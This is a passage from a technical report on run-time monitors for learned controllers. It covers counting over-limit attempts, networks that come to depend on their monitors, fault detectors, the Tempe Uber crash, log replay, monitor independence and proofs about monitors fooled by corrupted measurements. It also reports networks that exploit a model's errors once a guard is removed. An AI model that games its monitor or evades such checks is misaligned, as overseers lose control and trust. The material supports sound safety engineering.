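A sensor error can make a sound command look excessive. If the monitor's position sensor reads 1 m too far and the network has its own accurate sensor, the proposal to hold 2 m/s at a true 17.75 m is sound and the monitor intervenes by mistake. If both use the faulty sensor, the case is harder to judge. The command was still harmless, but the network proposed full speed at what it read as 18.75 m, which would have been too fast if the reading had been accurate. The log can record two verdicts, one that the monitor computes immediately from the readings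 and one that an investigator computes later from the best estimate of the true position. The second verdict is possible only if the log entry includes the readings.

The limit may also be too tight. If the owner lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.5 m/s without changing the network, it may go from making no attempts to making thousands. These count as attempts because the definition refers to the limit in force, but the network has not become any worse. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of visited states in which the proposed command lies outside the permitted ones, and treats a high rate as a sign that the monitor and the controller do not match. The rate alone cannot show which of them needs changing, so each log entry should include the value of the limit at the time.

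A series of commands that each looked acceptable can also lead to a breach. For example, a monitor that checks only speed would let the trolley run off the rail at 2 m/s. Only the command that takes the trolley out of the recoverable set counts as an attempt to exceed the position limit. The earlier commands were harmless, and no later command could have kept the trolley on the rail.

Other limits apply to quantities that build up over time. Each start of a motor may be permitted even though forty in a row would overheat it, so the state has to include the motor's temperature as well as its position and speed. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written laboratory rules into monitors for a robot. It handles a similar problem, since a beaker can overflow after several small pours. The monitor updates its record of each container's contents after every permitted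 transfer, so it checks the next pour against what is already in the beaker.

The last case is a request that the network withdraws before it takes effect. For example, the network sends a command for 3 m/s and replaces it with one for 1.5 m/s a few milliseconds later, before the motor has received either. This is an attempt under the definition, because the first command would have exceeded the limit if it had reached the actuator. The definition also needs a fixed point at which a command counts as proposed, and the natural one is its arrival at the monitor. Options that a planning program discards internally are therefore not proposals. A monitor that reads its input only once per cycle would miss a request withdrawn between reads, so two monitors with the same limits could report different totals for the same network.

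### Counting rules and better measures

Suppose the network requests 3 m/s for three seconds while the monitor holds the trolley at 2 m/s. At 20 commands a second, this could count as 60 attempts, one for each over-limit command, or as one episode, an unbroken period of pushing against a limit. Another network requests 3 m/s ten times in an hour, for a single cycle each time. The first network has six times as many over-limit commands as the second, but the second has ten times as many episodes. The command count also depends on how often the controller issues commands. At 100 commands a second, the same three seconds would count as 300 attempts.

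Counting episodes requires a rule for when each one ends. Oh and colleagues note that a controller that doesn't account for its monitor may cause chatter, or rapid switching between the controller and its backup. If the trolley's monitor steps in every other cycle, three seconds contain 30 separate interventions. If an episode ends only after half a second of acceptable commands, those interventions form one episode. A latched monitor, which leaves the backup in control after stepping in, would record a single intervention, so the log must keep recording the network's proposed commands while the backup is driving. Otherwise, the log would miss most of the attempts.

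Three measures describe how serious an attempt was. Its size is how far the command lies beyond its limit or how far the machine would have overrun. Its duration is how long the episode lasts. The remaining margin is the machine's distance from the edge of the recoverable set. For the trolley, this margin is the barrier function h, the length of rail that would be left after a full stop.

The next table applies these measures to three episodes. In the first two, the monitor clips the command to 2 m/s.

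| Measure | Requests 2.2 m/s from 2 m to 12 m | Requests 3 m/s from 10 m to 16 m | Proposes to hold 2 m/s at 18.75 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, by command | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 5 s | 3 s | 0.05 s |
| Size | 0.2 m/s | 1 m/s | 5 cm past the end |
| Smallest margin | 6.8 m | 2.8 m | 0.05 m |

The last of these has the lowest count, but it is the only one that would have sent the trolley off the rail within about a second. An auditor who sorted the log by margin would find it first.

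If a system has several protective layers, the log should record the size of each layer's correction separately. For one of Wang's networks, which had learned to copy past operation, the outer guard made 85% of the total correction. Comparing controllers by total correction would have mostly measured how often each one triggered that guard, and only slightly what it had learned about the comfort band.

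### Whose count LabGuard reports

Yang and colleagues attached the LabGuard monitor to a learned controller in a simulated laboratory, where a robot arm carried out 14 tasks such as stirring, heating a liquid and cleaning a beaker. LabGuard changed the proposed command on at most 0.5% of steps, and the average for each task ranged from 0.07% to 0.42%. The robot's success rate rose slightly on easy tasks and by about 13 percentage points on the two heating tasks.

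A rate of 0.5% sounds negligible, but on the trolley, with 72,000 cycles an hour, it would mean 360 interventions an hour.

In the same runs, the safety layer itself logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per run. It logged them only while it was active, so there is no matching figure for the robot without it. LabGuard also looks for violations by checking a proposed command before the robot acts, so some of the logged violations may be attempts that it blocked rather than exceedances.

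For one task, pouring under conditions designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, Yang and colleagues added a second count that also covers the robot without the safety layer:

| Pouring test | Without LabGuard | With LabGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 10% | 40% |
| Steps with an intervention | None | 3.2% |
| Violations per run | 2.8 | 0.6 |

With LabGuard, a run lasted 548 steps on average, so 3.2% amounts to about 18 interventions.

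Yang and colleagues obtained the second count by replaying each run through the same compiled checks that the safety layer uses, according to their appendix, although they describe the count as independent of that layer. The replay makes the two columns comparable, but it cannot reveal a danger that the checks do not cover.

In a separate test with 70 unsafe scenarios, LabGuard monitors built from the human-annotated rules caught 54. The other 16 needed checks that LabGuard lacks, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. When a language model translated the rules, the monitors caught only 41. The monitors built from human-annotated rules also raised four false alarms in 30 harmless scenarios. The fall from 2.8 to 0.6 is thus good evidence that LabGuard reduces the violations it can recognise. An outside check would have to measure the result another way, for example by weighing what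 the robot spilled.

### Whether networks come to depend on the monitor

A network always trained with a monitor may never learn to stay within the limits by itself. Hamilton and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training 880 networks, with ten random starting points for each training method. They then ran each network 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it, and called a network dependent if its performance dropped sharply without the monitor.

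Their answer was "sometimes". On a simple pendulum, removing the monitor usually made no difference. The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with a monitor that simulates its backup controller. The last column shows the number of steps per run on which the spacecraft broke a limit without the monitor.

| Training | Success with monitor | Success without | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|
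| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |

Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in networks that trained with a monitor. The first row makes this doubtful, because those networks trained without a monitor and still did far worse when run without one. Like the networks in the third row, they were not penalised in training for breaking a limit. The missing penalty probably explains more of the drop than training with a monitor does. The last row shows that a penalty for interventions does not always help, although in three dimensions the same method produced networks that docked in about 90% of runs with or without the monitor.

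One training method did much worse. It replaced each rejected command in the training data with the monitor's correction, as if the network had proposed it. With a switching monitor in the two-dimensional task, the resulting networks never docked, and the monitor overrode them on almost every step.

Later work has mostly studied a different case, in which the monitor is present in use but was absent in training. Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the monitor on a simulated car that earns points for circling quickly inside a boundary. The monitor was active in both tests. Networks trained with it scored 19.2 and were always safe, while those trained without it scored 9.0 and were safe in 98.4% of runs.

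Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found the same in a game where one four-legged robot has to get past another. With the monitor in both training and use, their robots won 77.5% of simulated games. The best method without a monitor won 68.1%, and adding the monitor only after training cut that win rate to 46.0% and left the share of safe games at about 69%. Wu and colleagues explain that networks trained without the monitor keep issuing unsafe commands, so the monitor interrupts them constantly.

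These results support training a network with the monitor that the machine will use. Oh and colleagues proved that, with a perfect monitor, the best network trained this way performs as well as the best safe controller of any kind. But the proof covers the network and monitor together. The reward depends only on the applied command, so an optimal network can still output a dangerous command in every cycle, as long as the monitor replaces it with a good one. The trolley network that always outputs a 110% command is a mild example.

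Attempts may become rarer during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a network learning to steer a drifting car. The monitor corrected the network heavily at first and much less later.

Few recent experiments remove the monitor from a trained network. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports violations about 0.2% of the time for a network trained with a monitor and under 5% for one trained without, but it tested each network only in its own training conditions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a simulated cart balancing a pole strayed about twice as far from its target state without the monitor. That test also removed the training penalty, so it cannot separate the two effects.

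Wang removed only the outer guard from the heating controllers and left the barrier filter in place. One network had learned to save energy by minimising the consumption that a second model predicted. With the guard, it used an average of 586 kWh per run. Without the guard, it found combinations of settings for which the model's predictions were badly wrong, a fault the guard had completely hidden. Consumption reached 2.6 million kWh, which is possible only in a simulation.

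A network may depend on its monitor even if the monitor rarely intervenes. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, one group of networks triggered only 1.7 interventions per run with the monitor on, but broke a limit on 36 steps per run with it off. They are an extreme example, because they almost never docked in either case. The gap probably arises because one timely intervention slows the spacecraft and prevents a long series of violations. An owner who wants to remove the trolley's monitor because it rarely acts should first run the network without it in simulation.

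## Telling hardware and software failures from bad decisions

A trolley can exceed its speed limit even if its neural network is faultless. The brake may have jammed, the speed sensor may read too low, or someone may have loaded last month's version of the network by mistake. Each cause needs a different repair, and retraining the network would not fix a jammed brake.

### Classes of failure

| Failure | Example on the trolley | Detector most likely to catch it |
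|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The speed sensor reads 13% too low | Comparison with other sensors |
| Actuator | The brake jams open | Comparison of predicted and measured response |
| Communication link | The cable to the motor breaks | Watchdog timer |
| Computer | The power supply fails | Watchdog timer |
| Software crash | The control program stops | Watchdog timer |
| Missed deadline | A command arrives 0.2 s late | Watchdog timer |
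| Corrupted or wrong model version | The controller runs last month's network | Checksum |
| Wrong output from working parts | The network proposes full speed near the end of the rail | Limit checks, detectors of unfamiliar inputs |

The last row is the case peculiar to learned controllers. Ordinary software can also run exactly as written and still do the wrong thing, but an engineer can then usually find the faulty line and the requirement it violates. A network has no such line because nothing in its source code traces back to what the designers intended, as Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

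A sensor failure can be hard to distinguish from a wrong output. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), warn that small changes in a network's input, including ordinary sensor noise, can lead to unsafe outputs. Suppose the trolley's position sensor is accurate to 1 cm and reads 18.61 m instead of 18.60 m, which makes the network switch from braking to full speed. The sensor is working within its specification, so this failure belongs in the last row.

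### Detectors for broken parts

A heartbeat is a short message that a part sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer at the receiving end counts down, resets with each message, and acts on its own if it reaches zero. The trolley's brake might have a watchdog that engages it after 0.15 s without a command. The brake would then engage if the program crashed, the computer failed or the cable broke, although the watchdog could not distinguish between these faults. At full speed the trolley travels 0.3 m while the timer runs down, so a monitor that allows for a broken cable has to start braking at 18.5 m instead of 18.8 m.

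A watchdog does not detect a program that keeps sending messages but no longer works correctly. If the code that reads the sensors freezes, the network will compute the same command from the same old measurement 20 times a second, and every message will arrive on time. A time stamp on each measurement reveals the problem.

A range check compares a value with fixed bounds. It catches a speed reading of 40 m/s, but not a reading of 2.0 m/s when the trolley is moving at 2.3 m/s. A plausibility check like the aviation standard's can catch that error by comparing the speed reading with the change in position. In one cycle the two distances differ by only 1.5 cm, which is too little to detect with a position sensor accurate to 1 cm. Over a second the difference grows to 30 cm. The check therefore needs more than one cycle to detect the error, and it does not show which of the two sensors is wrong.

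With three speed sensors, the monitor can take the middle reading, so one faulty sensor cannot give it a wrong speed. But this fails if the sensors share a weakness. Three sensors on the same wheel will all be wrong when the wheel slips. Similarly, if the controller and monitor share a sensor, a fault in it affects both.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and with a good method almost any change to the file changes the number. Before each run, the trolley's computer can compute the checksum of the network's coefficients and compare it with the approved version's. This catches a damaged file or the wrong network, but not memory errors that occur after the check. It also misses changes to the program that prepares the network's inputs, unless the checksum covers that program too. A badly trained network will also pass if it is the approved version.

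The residual is the difference between the response that a model of the machine predicts and the one that the sensors measure:

r = v_measured − v_predicted.

Once the trolley's brake responds, it should take 1 m/s off the speed in half a second. If a worn brake takes off only 0.5 m/s, the measured speed differs from the model's prediction by 0.5 m/s. This residual is far more than sensor noise would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause, which might be the brake, the speed sensor or a load heavier than the model assumes. The test also detects brake faults only when the brake is in use. On a level rail, a trolley with a jammed brake can run at constant speed for an hour with no residual, so it makes sense to test the brake at the start of each run. Detecting slow wear requires statistical tests over many runs.

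### One overspeed with three causes

Suppose the trolley is moving down a slight slope at 2.3 m/s, 0.3 m/s over its limit. Here are three ways this could have happened.

The network outputs a command of 2.3 m/s and the monitor clips it to 2 m/s, but the brake has jammed open, so the trolley keeps rolling at 2.3 m/s.

In a speed sensor failure, the network proposes a permitted speed of 2 m/s, but the motor regulates its speed using the faulty sensor, which reads 2.0 m/s when the trolley is moving at 2.3 m/s.

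The network proposes a bad command of 2.3 m/s, and the monitor passes it on because someone mistakenly set the monitor's limit to 2.5 m/s.

| Recorded signal | Jammed brake | Faulty speed sensor | Bad command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | 2.3 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Applied command | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Speed sensor | 2.3 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| Speed worked out from positions | 2.3 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 2.3 m/s |

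The faulty sensor makes the last two rows disagree. The applied command row distinguishes the jammed brake from the bad command, which would otherwise leave identical records. Without that row, the owner might blame the network, which proposed an excessive speed in both cases, then retrain it and send the trolley out again with the brake still jammed.

It is also better to record the applied command where the motor receives it, along with a signal from the brake itself, such as its electric current. If the monitor logs only the command it sent and the message never reaches the motor, the log will show 2.0 m/s while the motor is still following an earlier command for 2.3 m/s, so the lost message would look like a jammed brake.

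### Wrong outputs from working parts

None of these detectors will flag a network that misreads a clear image on a computer that is working properly. Limit checks will catch the resulting command if it is dangerous, but they do not show why the network produced it. Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs. One method, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, measures how much each new input differs from the training data.

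Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three detectors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One checks the operating conditions, using position and attitude data to confirm that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example no more than 3 nautical miles out. Such rules are easy to verify, but this detector had no data on weather or image quality, so it could not detect the fog, blur and noise they added to the test images.

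Another detector measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and edge content before the network processes it. If any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, the detector rejects the image. But an image can have ordinary values for all four and still show something new, such as a truck parked on the runway.

The remaining detector stores the ranges of certain values inside the network from when it correctly found runways in the training data, and rejects any detection whose values fall outside those ranges. It still accepts a wrong detection if the values fall within them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related check, which discards a prediction if the network has not found enough task-relevant features in the image.

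Dario and colleagues stress that a network's output on unfamiliar input is not necessarily wrong. A network may handle some new images well and fail on others that closely resemble its training data, and the reason can rarely be found. An "unfamiliar input" warning in a log is therefore only a clue to the cause of a failure, and the network may be at fault even when there is no warning.

A program can check a network's output against known geometry, however unfamiliar the image is. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that locates the four corners of a runway of known shape. The corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers, so two are left over for checking. The program finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners,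 calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares those locations with the network's. In a test with artificial errors, the far end of the runway was off by 184 m. No aircraft position could produce that shape, and the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones.

However, the check misses errors that shift all the corners together consistently, because the runway still has a possible shape. Valentin and colleagues note that this method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. They also warn against relying on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, because the network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

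### The taxiing demonstrations

Several teams have tested run-time monitors on a network used to steer an aircraft along the ground. Boeing's version, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. An ordinary controller then steers the aircraft. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

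Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins and its partners surrounded such a network with four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocity measured by satellite. The system normally prefers this estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
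- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and the system uses it only if both of the others are unavailable.

The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. It is meant to let the aircraft recover after a temporary intervention. The system can command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids needless stops on a runway.

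To provoke failures, the team trained the networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m., and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but he does not say which monitors triggered the interventions. The position monitors detect the aircraft's drift from the centreline, and would react the same way whether the cause was a bad estimate or a jammed nose wheel. Only the image monitor gives any evidence about the cause.

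Later work at NASA shows that a network can perform badly even when nothing is broken. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes tests of a taxiing network in a flight simulator at different times of day. The network's success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier in the morning the images were darker than those it had trained on, and at 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. A run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 m) of the centreline, a limit eight times as wide as Boeing's.

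He and colleagues also simulated a real hardware problem, dirt or an insect on the lens. The dirt did no harm in most positions, but the risk was high when it covered certain areas, including one near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. Stopping for every speck would cause many false alarms, so their monitor weighs an obstruction by its position in the image.

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), extended this into a long list of checks. These are some of them, with the failures they point to:

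| Check | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Camera reports that it is working, and brightness is normal | Broken or badly exposed camera |
| No lasting dark patch in a sensitive part of the image | Dirt on the lens |
| Network's outputs do not stay constant for long | Frozen camera or program |
| Network's outputs do not jump about | Unstable network or disturbed image |
| Aircraft is within the area covered by training | Working network in an unfamiliar situation |
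| Local time is between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Working network in unfamiliar light |
| Aircraft is not near the edge and still heading outwards for long | Any of these, or the steering |

The system also carries a second network, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to it when dirt covers an area that matters to the first network. He and Schumann took many of the thresholds from simulations, but they don't report detection or false-alarm rates for the finished monitor. Most of the checks tolerate short lapses to avoid too many alarms. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the aircraft similarly aborts only after a set number of consecutive failed checks.

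### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash in unusual detail because the system had recorded its own classifications and plans.

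The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and neighbouring lane |
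| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman crossing the road, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as newly detected, although it had been tracking her for seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

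The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. The car was doing 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

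The one-second delay was probably not the decisive error. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Less time than that remained when it detected the emergency. The system had lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when it failed to predict where she was going.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the factory braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system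 might have done somewhat worse.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

The crash belongs to the failure class in the last row of the first table. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Investigators also found that its data on the car's motion matched the data from the Volvo's own control modules, so a faulty speed record is unlikely. That comparison did not test the laser scanner, which supplied most of the classifications. The crash fits the class imperfectly, because not every mistake came from a classifier. The software also followed rules, written by people, that discarded the tracking history and delayed the braking.

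The record has a small gap, similar to the missing row for the trolley. The log contains the plan to slow down, but because of a communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun to carry it out before the operator took over.

### Replaying the recorded inputs

A recording like Uber's also allows replay, in which an investigator feeds the recorded inputs into the same version of the model and compares the outputs with those in the log. Replay differs from playing back a recording on a screen, which does not run the model again.

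Replaying the trolley's commands is simple because the network's only inputs are position and speed, and the log contains both. Anyone with the right copy of the network can recompute any command. Replaying a network that uses a camera requires every image it received. At 20 images a second, even a small black-and-white camera with 640 by 480 pixels produces about 22 GB of uncompressed images an hour.

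The investigator also needs the exact network and the programs around it, including those that prepare the inputs. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash therefore identifies the software by its full version number, 2018.071.3p1. If the controller has a memory, the replay has to start from the same internal state as the original run. Uber's system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, so a replay that began two seconds before the impact could predict a different path. A late or missing measurement can also change the result. Random numbers and small rounding differences between processors can too, so the investigator has to decide beforehand how closely the replay must match the original.

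If the replay reproduces a bad command, the computer ran that version of the network correctly on those inputs. This largely rules out a crash, a memory error or the wrong version, and leaves the network and its inputs as possible causes. If the replay produces a different command, the investigator should look for a corrupted file, an unrecorded input or a timing fault before blaming the training.

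Replay can then help to separate the two remaining possible causes, a sensor error and a bad decision by the network. Suppose the trolley's network proposed full speed when the trolley was at 19 m but its position sensor read 9 m. The investigator replaces 9 m with 19 m and runs the network again. If the network now proposes braking, the sensor error caused the bad command. If it still proposes full speed, repairing the sensor would not have prevented that command.

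Replay works well for a single command but less well for a whole run. Once a replayed command differs from the original, the later recordings no longer apply, because the trolley would have been somewhere else. From that point, the investigator needs a simulation of the machine and its surroundings, and the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

The Tempe investigation shows the difficulty. The NTSB describes a playback of the recorded data but does not mention rerunning it through the software version that was driving. It asked Uber what its later software changes would have done, and Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

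The early recognition is fairly good evidence, because until then the new software was receiving what the car had recorded. Once the software brakes, the recording is less reliable, because it shows the road as seen from a car that did not brake. The result also comes from the company itself, using software it had changed after studying this crash. It supports the idea that better prediction could have prevented the collision, but it is weak evidence about how the new version would handle a different pedestrian on another road.

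## What makes a monitor or an audit server independent

A monitor protects the trolley only from failures that leave the monitor working. If it runs on the same computer as the neural network, a crash of that computer stops both. An audit server can fail along with the trolley in the same way, and the people whose machine it records may also be able to delete its entries. A claim that a monitor or server is independent therefore needs to specify which parts or people it is independent of.

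### Kinds of independence

The table lists seven things a monitor or an audit server may share with the rest of the system, along with a failure that sharing each one lets through.

| Shared | On the trolley | Failure that passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The network and the monitor run on one processor | The processor freezes, and nothing orders the brake to engage |
| Power | One supply feeds the trolley and the audit server | A blown fuse ends the record just as the trolley fails |
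| Software | Both programs use the same code to turn sensor pulses into metres | A bug in that code gives both the same wrong position |
| Sensors | Both programs read one position sensor | The sensor reads 1 m short, and the monitor brakes too late |
| Design team | The same engineers build both programs | They forget that a loaded trolley needs more rail to stop, so neither program allows for it |
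| Administrator | One person can change the monitor's limits and edit the log | That person raises the speed limit for a night shift and deletes the evidence in the morning |
| Owner of the data | The trolley's owner also owns the log | After an accident the owner finds no record, and nobody else can look |

Sharing a sensor causes the most damage on the rail. When the sensor reads 18.75 m, the monitor blocks the command as it should, but the trolley is actually at 19.75 m. The trolley travels another 0.2 m before the brake responds and hits the end at 1.95 m/s. The log then shows it at 19 m, well within the limits. The only clue is that the speed drops to zero almost at once, faster than the brake could have stopped the trolley.

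Each kind of independence needs its own check. A monitor with its own processor and battery is still not independent if it reads the AI controller's sensor. A second design team helps only if it does more than follow the first team's specification. If that specification leaves out the machine's load, both teams will probably leave it out.

Parts that look separate can also interfere with each other, as the two radars on Uber's test car in Tempe could have. Some sharing is unavoidable because the network and the monitor must act on the same motor. The brake doesn't have to depend on power if a spring closes it whenever the current fails.

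### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure is an event that disables several parts at once. Even when such events are a small share of all failures, they can undo most of the benefit of a second layer.

Suppose that on one run in 100 the network proposes a command that would take the trolley off the rail, and that on one run in 100 the monitor fails to stop such a command. If the two failures are independent, they coincide with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 runs. Now suppose that 5% of each part's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. With p for the probability that one part fails and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

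βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0006.

Joint failures then occur about once in 1,700 runs, six times as often as they would if the failures were independent. Shared causes account for 85% of them. Halving only the separate failures would reduce the joint probability by about 12%, compared with about 42% for halving the fraction of failures with shared causes.

| Shared fraction of failures | Probability that both fail |
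|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 5% | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 20% | 0.0021 |

Shared failures often have mundane physical causes, such as heat in a common cabinet or a technician who makes the same mistake on both devices during one visit. Engineers usually estimate β, the beta factor, from failure records of similar equipment or from a checklist that scores how well the parts are separated. Shared failures are rare, so the records contain few of them and estimates of β are imprecise. If 2 of 40 recorded failures were shared, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. The joint probability could then be anywhere from 0.00016 to 0.0018, an elevenfold range. A newly trained network may have no failure records at all.

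Two parts can also fail together because they work in the same conditions, even if they share nothing else. For example, the network and the monitor might use separate cameras, with fog covering the rail on one run in ten. In fog, each fails with probability 0.1, regardless of whether the other does, and in clear air neither ever fails. Each part then fails on 1% of runs overall, as before, but both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of runs, ten times the figure for independent parts. Inspecting the wiring would not reveal this connection. The risk is realistic for learned controllers because their errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar conditions, as the NASA taxiing network's did in the early morning.

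### Monitors that read corrupted measurements

These calculations assume that failures have a rate, as random sensor errors do. Deliberately altered measurements have no such rate, because an attacker can choose when to alter them and by how much. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) contains a proof of how this affects a monitor. The paper studies a learned program that balances the load between the cells of a mobile phone network, with a monitor that can hand control to a verified fallback.

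If too many of the monitor's measurement channels may be corrupt, the same readings can fit both a safe state and an unsafe one. A monitor that relies on those channels then can't tell the two apart, however accurate its model or fast its computer, so it will either interrupt a safe system or fail to interrupt an unsafe one.

Leaving aside ordinary sensor noise, the proof also gives the exact condition under which a monitor can guarantee safety without needless interventions. If up to q channels may be corrupt, it must still be possible to work out the state after removing any 2q channels. Suppose one of the trolley's position sensors may be corrupt. If there are two sensors, and one reads 15 m while the other reads 19 m, the monitor cannot determine whether the trolley has 5 m of rail left or 1 m. With a third sensor it can, because the two sound sensors agree.

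The monitor does not always need the complete state, since it only has to determine which side of a limit the system is on. In a simulated ring of six cells, Al-Eryani found that the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if the limits applied to every cell, and three if the limit applied only to the total load.

Trusted channels, which an attacker cannot influence, can restore the guarantee. If they determine the state by themselves, the monitor does not need the others. In the same ring, six channels came from users' phones, and the trusted ones were counters inside the base stations. Two trusted counters let the monitor tolerate one corrupt phone channel, and a third let it tolerate corruption of all six. The trolley needs only one trusted position sensor, wired to the monitor alone, because successive positions also give the speed.

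A monitor without enough trusted channels can still keep the machine safe by acting on the most dangerous reading. If the readings are 15 m and 19 m, it treats 19 m as the trolley's position and brakes. However, this means a single corrupt sensor can stop the trolley at any time.

The numbers come from one small simulated network with a simplified linear model, and the proof assumes that the set of corrupt channels stays fixed. The reasoning applies to machines more readily than the numbers do. Digitally signing a reading would not change the result, because a signature identifies the sender but does not make the reading true. Agreement between several programs does not help either if they all depend on the same data. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 and the monitor caught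 it. When all five reasoned correctly from corrupted data, no score fell below 0.48, and the network left its safe range.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Corrupted sensors and shared power supplies are engineering problems, but a Florida lawsuit depended on the last two rows of the first table, the administrator and the owner of the data.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo. He later said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for automatic steering and speed control. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) (Insurance Journal, 2026). It then hit a parked SUV and two people standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

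The car's computer packed its crash data into a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Tesla can use such a file to make a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the process and the long dispute that followed. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, The Washington Post) adds that Tesla's system sent the car an automatic confirmation, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

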